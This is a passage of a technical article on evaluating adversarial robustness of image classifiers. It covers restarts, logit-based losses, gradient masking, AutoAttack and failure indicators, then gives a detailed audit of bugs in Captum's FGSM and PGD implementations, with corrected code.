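1 − (1 − q)^R

With q = 0.1, one start finds the adversarial example 10% of the time, and at least one of 20 starts finds it 88% of the time. An image counts as robust only if the model classifies it correctly after every run, so averaging the accuracies of the 20 runs would lose this gain. To save computation, the tester can restart the attack only on images that the model has classified correctly after every run so far.

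Restarts don't help when q is zero, which happens if the gradient vanishes throughout the ball. They also tend to repeat similar searches, because an untargeted attack often moves toward the same wrong class from every starting point. A tester can vary the search more by running a targeted attack toward each of several wrong classes.

Croce and Hein compared five random starts of untargeted APGD with nine targeted runs, one for each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, the targeted runs reduced accuracy further on 35 of 36 models. The largest difference was on a CIFAR-10 defence, where accuracy was 48.41% under the untargeted attack and 35.93% under the targeted one. Nine runs use more computation than five, which somewhat favours the targeted attack, but four more random starts would hardly have closed a gap of 12 points. On MNIST, the untargeted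 attack was usually slightly stronger.

### Why confident models lose their gradient

The probabilities of the wrong classes add up to 1 − p_y, so the cross-entropy gradient can also be written as:

∇_x L = sum over the wrong classes j of p_j (∇_x z_j − ∇_x z_y)

Every term has a wrong class's probability as a factor. With two classes, if the correct logit is larger by m, that factor is 1/(1 + exp(m)), or roughly exp(−m). When m is 20, it is about 2 in a billion.

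A small gradient alone doesn't weaken FGSM or L-infinity PGD, because they use only its signs. In Captum's tutorial, FGSM fooled the model on a truck picture with a wrong-class probability of only 0.0003. Rounding can weaken these attacks, however, because in 32-bit arithmetic p_y becomes exactly 1 once the correct logit's lead passes about 17. The correct logit's gradient is then multiplied by 1 − 1 = 0, so the attack stops lowering that logit and only raises the others. At a lead of around 100, the remaining probabilities also round to zero and the attack stops changing the image. L2 attacks can fail earlier if the gradient's length falls below the constant that implementations add to it before dividing.

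A model can reach this state without becoming more robust. Multiplying all its logits by 1,000 changes none of its predictions but makes the gaps between them 1,000 times larger. In the CIFAR-10 defence that had appeared to keep 79.67% accuracy under APGD with cross-entropy, almost every entry of the gradient was zero. When Croce and Hein divided the logits by a constant before running ordinary PGD, the gradient returned and the measured accuracy dropped sharply.

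Carlini and Wagner's loss avoids the probabilities altogether:

L_CW = (largest wrong logit) − z_y

Its gradient is ∇_x z_j − ∇_x z_y for the leading wrong class j, without the factor p_j. The loss is positive exactly when the model is wrong, whereas a cross-entropy of 1.5 in a ten-class problem may go with either a right or a wrong answer. However, multiplying the logits by a constant still multiplies this loss, and an extreme constant could again cause numerical trouble. Croce and Hein therefore divide by another difference of logits to get the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

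L_DLR = −(z_y − largest wrong logit) / (z_(1) − z_(3))

Here z_(1) and z_(3) are the largest and third-largest logits, so the formula needs at least three classes. For a correct logit of 30 and wrong logits of 10 and 5, the CW loss is −20 and the DLR loss is −20/25 = −0.8. Multiplying the logits by 10 changes the CW loss to −200 and leaves the DLR loss at −0.8. In Croce and Hein's comparison, the CW loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on a single model and never more than 5 points better.

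*Defeating Zero Gradients*, a tutorial for the attack library SecML-Torch, demonstrates the repair on defensive distillation. In this defence, the developer trains one network with a softmax that divides the logits by a temperature T, then trains a second network at the same temperature on the first one's probabilities. At inference the developer sets the temperature back to 1, which leaves the second network's logits very large and saturates its softmax.

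The tutorial attacks the second network on MNIST with a budget of 0.3 and 200 steps of 0.005. The steps can cover a total of 1.0, more than three times the budget, but the robust accuracy is 1.00. Changing only the loss, from cross-entropy to the difference of logits, lowers it to 0.00. The tutorial uses only three digits, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but don't measure how often it occurs. The tutorial also attacks the first network with ordinary PGD and passes the resulting images to the second, which misclassifies all three.

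No loss is best for every model. The 2017 MNIST network had 93.2% accuracy under 40-step PGD with cross-entropy and 94.0% with the CW loss, so cross-entropy gave the slightly stronger attack. Cross-entropy also did best in Croce and Hein's tests of randomised defences. Carlini and Wagner's attack plateaued early in the 2026 *SDM* experiments, which showed that a logit-based loss does not make up for a weak search. Evaluators usually try several losses, since the runs take little compute.

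### Defences that hid their gradients

Saturated logits are one cause of gradient masking. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They studied nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018 whose developers claimed robustness to white-box attacks without a formal proof. Seven relied on such masking, and new attacks broke six of these completely and one partly.

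The seven defences hid the gradient in three ways, and each needs its own remedy.

Some defenses pass the image through an operation without a useful derivative. Thermometer encoding, for example, replaces a pixel value of 0.66 with the bits 1111110000. A slight change to the pixel usually leaves these bits unchanged, so the derivative is zero. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding to compute the prediction but replaced it with a smooth ramp to compute the gradient. For preprocessing that returns nearly the same image, such as JPEG compression, they treated the operation as the identity in the backward pass. They call this method backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps.

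Other defences make random choices at each prediction, and a gradient computed for one choice may be useless for the next. In expectation over transformation (EOT), the attacker averages the gradient over k random choices before each step, which reduces the noise by a factor of √k. One defence randomly switches off units inside the network. Its developers had tested it with a single gradient step, but averaging ten gradients per step reduced its accuracy to 0%.

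Defences that repeatedly process the image before classifying it behave like an extremely deep network, in which gradients vanish or explode. Against them, the attacker can approximate the gradient with BPDA or rewrite the problem to search only over images that the processing leaves unchanged.

| Defence | Accuracy in the developers' tests | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding (CIFAR-10) | 50% | 0% |
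| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | 80% | 30% |
| Rebuilding the image from clean patches, and similar transformations (ImageNet) | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend, which moves the image towards more probable ones (CIFAR-10) | 46% | 9% |

The budget was an L-infinity radius of 0.031 (about 8/255) for every row except the image transformations, which had an L2 budget. Mądry's adversarial training reached 47% in the same study without any encoding, compared with 30% for adversarial training with the encoding. The encoding had weakened the attack that the developers used in training, so their network did not learn to withstand a stronger one. Adversarial training and a variant of it were the only two defences whose claimed robustness the new attacks could not reduce.

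Simple mistakes also persisted. Pintor and colleagues mention two published evaluations that had used only seven and ten steps of PGD.

### AutoAttack and its limits

Croce and Hein designed AutoAttack to leave the tester nothing to tune. Its four attacks run with fixed settings:

- APGD with cross-entropy, in one run of 100 steps.
- APGD with a targeted DLR loss, in nine runs of 100 steps, one for each of nine wrong classes.
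- Targeted FAB, the smallest-change search, also with nine classes and 100 steps each.
- Square Attack, the gradient-free random search, with 5,000 queries to the model.

An image counts as robust only if it survives all four attacks. Requiring all four matters because each one fails badly on some models. Compared with the best of the four on the same model, APGD with cross-entropy was up to 89 points worse, Square Attack up to 70, FAB up to 59 and APGD with DLR up to 12.

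Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 non-randomised models, and all but one had lower robust accuracy under it than their developers had reported. The difference exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for 8. For the remaining model, AutoAttack came within 0.03 points of the developers' figure, which they had obtained with 180 restarts of 200 steps each.

Researchers disagree about whether a sound evaluation can be automated. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) broke thirteen defences from leading conferences, although the developers had already tried attacks adapted to their designs. No single strategy would have broken all thirteen, and Tramèr and colleagues conclude that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. Croce and Hein's work partly supports this. For nine randomised models, they had to average 20 gradients per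 step, modify Square Attack and leave out FAB, and then found drops of more than 10 points for seven. They present AutoAttack as the minimum test for a new defence, which is compatible with Tramèr and colleagues' conclusion.

Pan's 2026 results suggest that for ordinary adversarial training, the other attacks may add little to APGD. Those attacks matter more for a defence with an unusual component.

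### Signs that an attack is failing

Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masked gradients. They include two of the suspicious budget curves described earlier, in which a larger budget doesn't raise the success rate or an unlimited one doesn't bring it to 100%. The other three are:

- One-step attacks succeed more often than iterative ones.
- Black-box attacks succeed more often than white-box ones.
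- Random sampling finds adversarial examples that the gradient attack missed.

"Thermometer Encoding: One Hot Way To Resist Adversarial Examples" contains such a result. Images made to fool a different network reduced the defended model's accuracy to 67%, while the paper's white-box attack reduced it only to 80%.

Athalye and colleagues warned that the list may not cover every case, but researchers began to treat it as a test that a defence could pass. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) object to this use in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*. They studied defences that inject random noise into the network, and argue that the five signs don't characterise all forms of hidden gradients, so a defence that shows none of the signs may still hide its gradients.

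Pintor and colleagues look inside the attack instead of at its final success rate. They define six indicators, which a program can compute for each image:

| Indicator | When it raises an alarm | Suggested repair |
|---|---|---|
| Unavailable gradient | The input gradient is zero or its computation fails | BPDA |
| Unstable predictions | The loss at 100 random points within an L2 distance of 0.001 differs from the original loss by 10% or more on average | EOT |
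| Silent success | The last point fails but an earlier one fooled the model | Return the best point |
| Incomplete optimisation | The last ten steps still account for at least 1% of the total improvement in the loss | More steps or a larger step size |
| Transfer failure | The attack fools a simplified stand-in for the model but not the model itself | Include every part of the defence in the attack |
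| Unconstrained failure | The attack fails even without a budget | A different loss |

These indicators can also miss a fault. In the one-variable example with a step of 0.4, the best loss reaches 0.08 after one step and then stays there. The indicator for incomplete optimisation therefore isn't triggered, although the attack is stuck at about two thirds of the maximum. A flat loss curve means that the search has stopped improving, and the only way to check whether it stopped too early is to try another step size or starting point. Pintor and colleagues compare their method to software testing, which can find known faults but can't prove that a program has none.

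### Checks to run

A tester can carry out most of these checks in an afternoon on a few hundred images:

1. Compute αT and compare it with 2ε.
2. Raise the budget to the full pixel range, where accuracy should fall to zero. The step size has to grow with the budget. Twenty steps of 2/255 move a pixel by at most 40/255, so with a fixed step the accuracy would level off whatever the model. That would produce a flat curve like the one that Fox and colleagues reported in 2025, although other faults could produce it too.
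3. Print the share of gradient entries that are exactly zero. If it is high on correctly classified images, switch to a logit-based loss.
4. Compute the gradient twice for the same image. If the two results differ, the model makes random choices and the attack needs averaging.
5. Try steps of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, the sizes in Croce and Hein's comparison, and keep the worst result for each image.
6. Double the number of steps, then the number of restarts, until the accuracy stops falling.
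7. Run FGSM and a random search on the images that survived PGD. Athalye and colleagues suggest at least 100,000 random points per image, so a handful of images will do. Any success means that PGD needs repair.
8. Run the same attack code on a public model with a known result. The 2017 CIFAR-10 network has 44.04% accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255, so a PGD script that leaves it at 60% has a fault that has nothing to do with the new defence.

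## How Captum implements the two attacks

Both attacks are in the captum.robust module, which was added in version 0.4.0. Kokhlikyan and colleagues released that version on 7 July 2021, and Meta AI announced it on 21 September. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, a copy of the release notes, lists only one later change to the attacks: version 0.6.0, released in December 2022, added an optional mask that restricts which input values an attack may change. The notes for 0.7.0 and 0.8.0 list no fixes to either attack. In July 2026, the current version on PyPI was 0.9.0, released on 17 April, which requires Python 3.10 and PyTorch 2.3 or later.

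This section describes the code that Captum's website published in February and March 2026, shortly before version 0.9.0. The reference page published after that release, Captum's *Robustness*, gives the same arguments and defaults, but 0.9.0 may have changed the underlying code. The faults described below are inferred from the code and from PyTorch's rules for tensors (its arrays of numbers), so a short test is needed to confirm them in a particular version.

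### FGSM from input to output

A user creates an FGSM object from a model and then calls its perturb method on a batch of inputs. For 64 CIFAR-10 pictures, the batch is a tensor of shape (64, 3, 32, 32). Captum processes it in seven steps:

1. `_format_tensor_into_tuples` puts a single tensor into a tuple of length one, so the same code can handle models with several inputs. If the user gave no mask, the number 1 takes its place.
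2. `apply_gradient_requirements` switches on gradient tracking for the inputs and records which of them already had it on.
3. An inner function, `_forward_with_loss`, runs the model and computes the loss. If the user supplied no loss function, it takes minus the log of every output, and `_select_targets` picks the entry for each picture's label.
4. `compute_gradients` calls the inner function and differentiates the losses with respect to the inputs.
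5. `undo_gradient_requirements` returns gradient tracking to its earlier state.
6. `_perturb` takes the sign step.
7. `bound` clips the result to the permitted range, and `_format_output` takes a single tensor back out of its tuple.

With g for the input gradient and m for the mask, the sixth step is:

x′_i = x_i + s · ε · sign(g_i) · m_i, if |g_i| > 10⁻⁶

x′_i = x_i, otherwise

Here s is 1 for an untargeted attack and −1 for a targeted one. Apart from the mask and the threshold of 10⁻⁶, this is the textbook formula.

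The formatting functions come from an internal module, `captum._utils.common`, and the three gradient functions come from another, `captum._utils.gradient`. Captum's attribution methods use them too. Saliency, which scores each pixel by the gradient of a class score, calls `apply_gradient_requirements` and `compute_gradients`, as an error trace in the PyTorch forum post *Captum Atrribute Error* shows. The source code of DeepLift, another attribution method, imports two of the three gradient functions.

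In April 2021, a Captum maintainer posted the body of `compute_gradients` in a GitHub discussion, which is copied in Lightrun's *running backward on a loss function which contain explanation*. The function checks that the first loss in the batch is a single number, splits the batch into separate losses, and passes them all to one call of `torch.autograd.grad`. According to PyTorch's *torch.autograd.grad*, that call returns the sum of the outputs' gradients. Each picture still gets the correct gradient as long as its loss depends only on that picture, because the other 63 losses contribute zero.

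In training mode, batch normalisation breaks this condition because it rescales each image using the statistics of the whole batch, and dropout makes the gradient random. Captum doesn't switch the model to evaluation mode, so the user has to call `model.eval()` first.

The check on the first loss also determines which loss functions work. By default, PyTorch's `CrossEntropyLoss` averages over the batch and returns a tensor with no dimensions. This tensor has no first entry, so the attack stops with an error. The user must create the loss with `reduction="none"`, which returns one value per picture. The reference page specifies this for PGD, whose loss function should return "the loss for each input tensor", but for FGSM it mentions only "a loss tensor".

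### The PGD loop

Captum's PGD class creates an FGSM object of its own and uses it for every step. It gives that object the model and the loss function but no bounds, so FGSM doesn't clip anything before the projection. If the user asks for a random start, the attack first moves each input to a random point in the norm ball and clips it. It then repeats four operations:

1. Call `fgsm.perturb` on the current inputs, with the PGD step size as FGSM's ε.
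2. Subtract the original inputs to get the total change, and project that change onto the norm ball. For L-infinity, `torch.clamp` limits each entry to between −radius and radius. For L2, `torch.renorm` shortens the change for any example whose Euclidean length exceeds the radius.
3. Clip the result to the permitted range.
4. Detach the result from the record of operations that PyTorch uses for differentiation, so that the next gradient doesn't reach back through earlier steps.

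The formula in the documentation evaluates the gradient at the original x, the same error as the misprint in the 2017 paper, but the loop in the code correctly evaluates it at the current point.

PGD with one step, a step size equal to its radius and no random start should return the same output as FGSM for the same budget. Comparing the two outputs is a quick way to test an installation.

The loop runs for the full number of steps and returns the last point, even if an earlier one fooled the model and the last one doesn't. Pintor and colleagues found this silent failure in four other attack libraries. Captum's PGD also has no argument for restarts, so a user who wants them has to call it repeatedly and combine the results.

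### The arguments

| Argument | Used by | Default | Meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| `forward_func` | both, at creation | required | The model, or any function that returns its outputs |
| `loss_func` | both, at creation | minus the log of the output | A function of the outputs and the target that returns one loss per example |
| `lower_bound`, `upper_bound` | both, at creation | −∞ and ∞ | The permitted range of every input value |
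| `inputs` | both | required | A tensor or a tuple of tensors, with the examples along the first dimension |
| `target` | both | required | The true labels, or the wanted labels in a targeted attack |
| `epsilon` | FGSM | required | The perturbation budget |
| `radius` | PGD | required | The perturbation budget |
| `step_size` | PGD | required | How far one step moves each input value |
| `step_num` | PGD | required | The number of steps |
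| `additional_forward_args` | both | none | Further arguments for the model, which the attack leaves alone |
| `targeted` | both | False | Whether to lower the loss for `target` instead of raising it |
| `random_start` | PGD | False | Whether to begin at a random point in the ball |
| `norm` | PGD | `"Linf"` | The norm that defines the ball, `"Linf"` or `"L2"` |
| `mask` | both | none | Zeros for values that must stay fixed and ones for the rest |

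Because `forward_func` can be any function, a user can wrap a model that returns more than class scores. The forum user's network returned two outputs as a tuple, and Captum failed because a tuple has no shape. Returning only the class scores solved the problem.

The type of `target` depends on the loss. With the default loss, a single integer applies to every example, and a list or one-dimensional tensor gives each example its own label. If the output has more than two dimensions, as in a segmentation model that scores every class at every pixel, the target is a tuple, such as (class, row, column), that selects one score. In the segmentation case, the default attack therefore aims at a single pixel's classification. Captum passes `target` unchanged to a custom loss function, so `CrossEntropyLoss` needs a tensor of labels, not a plain integer.

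When the input is a tuple of tensors, such as a photograph and a table of measurements, FGSM uses the same `epsilon` for every tensor, whatever its units. PGD also applies one `radius` to each tensor separately. Under L-infinity, this is equivalent to applying the same radius to the combined input. Under L2, each of k tensors can change by the full radius, so the combined change can be up to √k times the radius, or about 1.41 times for two tensors.

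To attack only the photograph, a user can pass the measurements through `additional_forward_args`, which Captum gives to the model after the inputs. Integer inputs such as word indices also belong there, because PyTorch can't compute gradients for them. If the model expects the fixed input first, the user can reorder the arguments in a wrapper.

The mask, which must have the same shape as the inputs, can restrict the attack to part of a tensor, such as a patch of the picture. Captum multiplies the step and the random start by the mask, but the final clipping applies to every value, so a value with a mask of zero still changes if it is outside the permitted range. The documentation allows only zeros and ones in the mask, but FGSM would also accept other numbers and scale each value's step by them. With such a mask, PGD would still project onto a ball with a single radius.

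According to the documentation, `step_num` "usually guarantees that the perturbation can reach the border", but the code does not compare the step size times the number of steps with the radius. The tutorial uses seven steps of 0.02, which total 0.14, slightly more than its radius of 0.13.

### A usage example

The following code measures robust accuracy on one batch, for a model that takes pictures with values from 0 to 1 and returns logits:

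```python
import torch
from captum.robust import FGSM, PGD

model.eval()
loss = torch.nn.CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none")

fgsm = FGSM(model, loss, lower_bound=0.0, upper_bound=1.0)
pgd = PGD(model, loss, lower_bound=0.0, upper_bound=1.0)
fgsm.zero_thresh = 0.0
pgd.fgsm.zero_thresh = 0.0

def is_correct(x):
    with torch.no_grad():
        return model(x).argmax(dim=1) == labels

survived = is_correct(images)
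survived &= is_correct(fgsm.perturb(images, epsilon=8/255, target=labels))
for _ in range(5):
    attacked = pgd.perturb(images, radius=8/255, step_size=1/255,
                           step_num=20, target=labels, random_start=True)
    survived &= is_correct(attacked)

print(survived.float().mean())
```

The code counts an image as robust only if the model still classifies it correctly after every attack. It sets the step size by the 2.5ε/T rule. For a targeted attack, the user would pass the desired labels as `target` and set `targeted=True`.

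The example replaces Captum's defaults for the loss, the bounds, the gradient threshold and the random start. Each of those defaults can distort the measured robustness.

### The default loss needs probabilities

If the user doesn't supply a loss function, both attacks use:

L = −log(output for the target class)

This is cross-entropy when the model returns probabilities. However, most PyTorch classifiers return logits, because `CrossEntropyLoss` applies the softmax itself. For a logit z_y, the gradient of the default loss is:

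∇_x L = −∇_x z_y / z_y

If z_y is positive, FGSM steps against ∇_x z_y and lowers the true class's logit, as intended. The step does not depend on the other logits, which may also fall, so it can be weaker than one based on cross-entropy.

If z_y is negative, the two minus signs cancel and FGSM raises the true class's logit. The loss is NaN ("not a number") because a negative number has no real logarithm, but PyTorch still computes the derivative of log z as 1/z, which is finite. The attack therefore moves the picture in the wrong direction without raising an error.

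A model can be right even when the correct class has a negative logit. Suppose three classes have logits of −1, −3 and −4, and the first is correct. The model gives that class a probability of 0.84, and the default attack makes the model more confident in it. Adding 10 to each logit, which gives 9, 7 and 6, leaves every probability the same but reverses the attack's direction, so that it works as intended.

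PGD has a further problem with logits. Suppose the true logit starts at 5 and each step changes it by 2. The attack lowers it to 3, 1 and −1, but the sign then reverses and the next step raises it to 1. It keeps alternating between −1 and 1, however many steps the user allows. The picture is misclassified only if some other logit is higher at the last step. Cross-entropy doesn't cause this reversal at zero, so the attack would continue.

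In the untargeted attack, the selected logit is drawn towards zero. A targeted attack drives it away from zero. It raises a positive target logit and lowers a negative one:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x z_t / z_t)

An attacker's target classes often have negative logits, so the default loss is likely to fail where a targeted attack is most useful.

Captum's CIFAR-10 tutorial runs FGSM with the default loss on a network that returns logits. The attack happens to work on the tutorial's truck image because the logit for the true class starts well above zero. FGSM lowers it to just below zero, and a second step would have raised it again. The tutorial switches to cross-entropy for its targeted PGD example.

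Models that end in a log-softmax layer return log-probabilities, which are never positive. With the default loss, untargeted attacks on these models raise the true class's probability on every picture, as far as the linear approximation holds. This error is easy to notice because accuracy under attack will probably be higher than clean accuracy.

| Model returns | Captum's default loss | `CrossEntropyLoss(reduction="none")` |
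|---|---|---|
| Logits | Wrong direction if the selected logit is negative | Correct |
| Probabilities | Correct, apart from rounding | Applies softmax twice, which distorts the gradient |
| Log-probabilities | Wrong direction | Correct |

Two-class models with a single sigmoid output need a custom loss function. The only valid target index is 0, so the default loss treats every example as positive, and on negative examples the attack raises the model's predicted probability of the correct class. Binary cross-entropy that returns one loss value per example avoids this.

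### Small gradients leave pixels unmoved

Captum treats a gradient entry of 10⁻⁶ or less in absolute value as zero and leaves the corresponding input value unchanged, probably to ignore rounding noise. But the sign of a small entry can still be useful to FGSM, and every entry is small when the model is confident.

With two classes and probabilities as outputs, an entry of the cross-entropy gradient is:

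g_i = (1 − p_y) · h_i

Here h_i is the derivative of the wrong logit minus the true logit with respect to input value i. Captum leaves the value unmoved when (1 − p_y) · |h_i| ≤ 10⁻⁶. The confidence at which this happens depends on the scale of the input:

| Size of h_i | Entry counts as zero once p_y reaches | True logit's lead at that point |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.999999 | 13.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.9999 | 9.2 |
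| 0.01/255 | 0.9745 | 3.6 |

The last row shows the same model as the second, but with pixel values from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1. Each unit is then 255 times smaller, and so is the derivative. Captum's documentation gives 0–255 as its example of bounds, and on that scale the attack could stop working when the model's confidence is only 97.5%.

If every entry of an image's gradient is below the threshold, FGSM returns the image unchanged. PGD does too, regardless of the number of steps, unless it uses a random start, in which case it probably stays at the random starting point. The image then counts as robust even though the attack never searched for an adversarial perturbation.

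This can happen with ordinary networks. The shortest gradient in AI Village's tutorial has a Euclidean length of 0.000002, so at most three of its entries can exceed 10⁻⁶ in magnitude, because four would make it longer. If Captum used the same loss on that image, it would change at most three of the image's values.

If only some gradient entries are below the threshold, the attack is usually only slightly weaker, because those entries correspond to the input values that affect the loss least. Targeted attacks are also less affected, because their gradient has the factor 1 − p_t, which is close to 1 while the target class is still improbable.

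Setting `zero_thresh` to 0 removes the problem, as in the example above. PGD has no `zero_thresh` attribute, so the user must set it on PGD's internal FGSM object. A tester looking for vanished gradients in Captum's default configuration should count gradient entries with magnitude 10⁻⁶ or less, not only exact zeros.

The default loss has a second numerical fault, which a lower threshold doesn't fix. When one logit is about 100 below the largest, softmax rounds its probability to exactly 0. If that class isn't the target, PyTorch divides an incoming gradient of 0 by this probability when it differentiates the logarithm. The result is NaN, which spreads through the softmax to every pixel of the picture. The comparison NaN > 10⁻⁶ is false, so Captum returns the picture unchanged and reports no error. `CrossEntropyLoss` on logits avoids this division because it computes the logarithm and the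 softmax together.

### Starting point and bounds

Without a random start, Captum's PGD is the basic iterative method of Kurakin and colleagues, so running it more than once helps only with `random_start=True`. The L-infinity random start draws each entry uniformly between −radius and radius and works on any device.

The infinite default bounds can make a model look less robust than it is. A white pixel at 1 can rise to 1 + 8/255, which a standard image file cannot store. On MNIST at a budget of 0.3, the attack can lower blank pixels to −0.3 and raise fully inked ones to 1.3. Saving the image to a file would remove some of the resulting errors.

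The two bounds are single numbers, but normalised ImageNet data have a different valid range in each colour channel. Users can replace Captum's `bound` attribute with a function that clips each channel separately. Putting normalisation inside the model, as suggested earlier, is simpler.

### With L2, the step is still a sign step

Choosing `norm="L2"` changes the projection and the random start, but not the step PGD takes. PGD still calls FGSM, which moves every input value by the full step size in the direction of the gradient's sign. The correct L2 step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign.

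For a linear loss, one can calculate how much this costs. Let g be the gradient, with d entries that are all above the threshold, and let ε be the radius. The best allowed change points along g and raises the loss by ε‖g‖₂. A sign step of any size points along sign(g), which has length √d. Starting from the original picture, every further step points the same way, so after projection the change is at most:

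δ = ε · sign(g) / √d

This raises the loss by ε‖g‖₁/√d. As a share of the best possible gain, that is:

‖g‖₁ / (√d · ‖g‖₂)

The share is 1 if all entries of g have the same absolute value. For the three weights used earlier, (2, −1, 0.5), it is 3.5/(1.732 × 2.291) ≈ 0.88. If the entries are Gaussian with mean zero and standard deviation σ, their average absolute value is σ√(2/π), while ‖g‖₂ is close to σ√d. The share is then √(2/π) ≈ 0.80, so an attack of nominal radius 0.5 gains only as much as a correct attack of radius 0.40.

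The share is smaller when a few pixels dominate the gradient. It is 0.71 for a Laplace distribution, which has more extreme values than a Gaussian. It is about 0.1 if 1% of the entries carry nearly all of the gradient and the rest are tiny but above the threshold.

Taking more steps doesn't fix this, because Captum's L2 attack ends at the point on the surface of the ball where the total change points along the gradient's sign, rather than along the gradient itself as in a correct L2 attack. These directions differ unless all the gradient's entries have the same magnitude. On a curved loss, the shortfall may be smaller or larger than the linear formula predicts.

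Captum also applies the step size to each value separately, rather than using it as the L2 length of the whole step. Under the usual rule of 2.5ε/T, an L2 attack with a radius of 0.5 and 20 steps would take steps of length 0.0625. If the user passes 0.0625 to Captum, each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image changes by that amount, so the step has a length of 3.46. That is about seven times the radius, so each projection undoes most of the progress made by earlier steps. To get a step of length 0.0625, the user has to pass 0.0625/√3,072, or about 0.0011.

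One can correct the direction without rewriting PGD, by replacing the FGSM object inside it:

```python
class L2Step(FGSM):
    def _perturb(self, inputs, grads, epsilon, targeted, masks):
        direction = -1 if targeted else 1
        moved = []
        for x, g, m in zip(inputs, grads, masks):
            g = g * m
            length = g.flatten(1).norm(dim=1).clamp_min(1e-12)
            length = length.view(-1, *[1] * (g.dim() - 1))
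            moved.append(x + direction * epsilon * g / length)
        return tuple(moved)

pgd.fgsm = L2Step(model, loss)
```

With this replacement, `step_size` is the Euclidean length of each step, and the L2 projection still applies. Since `_perturb` is an internal method, a later version of Captum might change it.

### The L2 random start fails on most batches

To draw a random point in an L2 ball, Captum first picks a random direction for each picture and scales it to length 1. It then multiplies the direction by a random distance:

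r = radius · U^(1/d)

Here U is uniform between 0 and 1. The exponent is correct because the volume of a ball grows with the d-th power of its radius. For an input with 3,072 values, nearly all the volume is close to the surface, and half of the starting points are more than 99.97% of the way from the center to the surface.

The fault is in how the code multiplies distances by directions. For a batch of N pictures, the distances have shape (N) and the directions have shape (N, 3, 32, 32). PyTorch matches shapes from the last dimension backwards, so the distances need three extra dimensions, giving (N, 1, 1, 1). The code calculates the number of extra dimensions from the distances instead of the directions. Because the distances have only one dimension, the code adds none, and PyTorch compares N with the picture's width of 32.

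For CIFAR-10, this works as intended only when N is 1. A batch of 64 raises an error. A batch of 32 runs because 32 is also the image width, but the code then applies the 32 distances to the columns of every picture instead of applying one distance to each picture. Since all the distances are almost equal to the radius and none exceeds it, the starting points stay inside the ball and hardly differ from correct ones. A developer who tested only single pictures or batches of 32 would not notice the fault.

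On a GPU, even a single picture should cause an error. The code draws U without naming a device, so PyTorch puts it in main memory unless the user has changed the default. The directions are on the GPU with the picture, and PyTorch can't multiply tensors on different devices unless one of them has no dimensions. The distance for a single picture has one dimension.

Drawing U with `device=u.device` and counting the extra dimensions with `u.dim()` instead of `r.dim()` would fix both faults in `_random_point`. The L2 attack in Torchattacks also draws a random direction for each picture, but it reshapes the lengths to fit the batch. Until Captum's code changes, users can make these two small edits in a subclass of PGD. If they instead add the random start themselves and pass the result as `inputs`, PGD will centre the ball on the random point and could return a picture up to twice the allowed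 radius away from the original.

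## Captum's tools for comparing attacks and finding the smallest one

Each call to FGSM or PGD perturbs one batch at one setting. `captum.robust` also has two classes that run attacks repeatedly. `AttackComparator` measures a model's performance under several attacks, and `MinParamPerturbation` searches for the smallest parameter value at which one attack makes the model err. Both accept any function that changes an input, so a user can also test rotation or blur.

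### Comparing several attacks

A user creates an `AttackComparator` from a model, a metric function and, optionally, a preprocessing function such as normalisation. The metric function takes the model's output and the labels and returns one or more numbers per picture, such as whether the prediction is correct.

The `add_attack` method registers each attack under a name. Fixed settings such as `epsilon` go into `attack_kwargs`. Arguments that change with every batch, such as the labels that FGSM needs, go by name into `additional_attack_arg_names`, and the user passes their values to `evaluate`. For each batch, `evaluate` then does the following:

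1. It preprocesses the clean pictures, runs the model and stores the metric under "Original".
2. It runs every attack `num_attempts` times and computes the metric each time.
3. For each picture, it stores the mean over the attempts and, if there was more than one, the minimum and maximum.
4. It averages these values over the batch and adds the averages to a running summary, which `summary()` returns and `reset()` clears.

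Captum's PGD has no restart argument, but repeated attempts serve the same purpose. With `random_start=True` and `num_attempts=20`, the minimum accuracy is the worst result over 20 restarts. If the metric is a loss, the worst result is the maximum. Captum takes the minimum and maximum of each metric separately, so the lowest logit and the lowest probability may come from different attempts.

In Captum's source code, the running summary gives every batch equal weight. If a tester splits the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test pictures into batches of 64, the last batch has only 16 pictures, and each of them counts four times as much as a picture in any other batch. This can shift the result by at most half a percentage point.

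The summary also keeps the attacks apart, whereas robust accuracy should count only pictures that survive all of them. The values that `evaluate` returns for each picture make this easy to calculate. For a metric with an `accuracy` field, a single FGSM attempt and several PGD attempts, the code is:

```python
r = comparator.evaluate(images, target=labels)
robust = torch.stack([r["Original"].accuracy,
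                      r["FGSM"]["mean"].accuracy,
                      r["PGD"]["min"].accuracy]).amin(dim=0)
```

The usage example in Captum's documentation doesn't run as printed. It uses the arguments `model` and `additional_args`, which the class does not accept, and it passes the labels as `targets`, although FGSM's argument is named `target`.

### Before or after preprocessing

By default, `AttackComparator` attacks the raw image and then preprocesses the result, while `MinParamPerturbation` preprocesses the image first and then attacks it. The `apply_before_preproc` argument sets this order in both classes, and it defaults to True in `AttackComparator` and False in `MinParamPerturbation`.

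The order of perturbation and preprocessing changes the units of epsilon. The tutorial's normalisation subtracts 0.5 and divides by 0.5, so an epsilon of 8/255 allows a change of 8 brightness steps if applied before preprocessing but only 4 if applied after it. A tester who copies epsilon from a tool that perturbs before preprocessing to one that perturbs after it halves the maximum perturbation without warning.

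A gradient attack can go wrong even when the flag is set correctly, because FGSM calls the model it received at creation without applying the comparator's preprocessing function. If that model takes normalised pictures and FGSM runs before preprocessing, the attack follows the gradient at the raw picture, which is the wrong input. The comparator normalises the result only afterwards. Making normalisation the model's first layer and leaving out `preproc_fn` avoids both problems.

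Ordinary image transformations, by contrast, need to be applied before normalisation. For example, torchvision's random rotation fills the empty corners with zeros, which are black in a raw image but mid-grey in the tutorial's normalised images.

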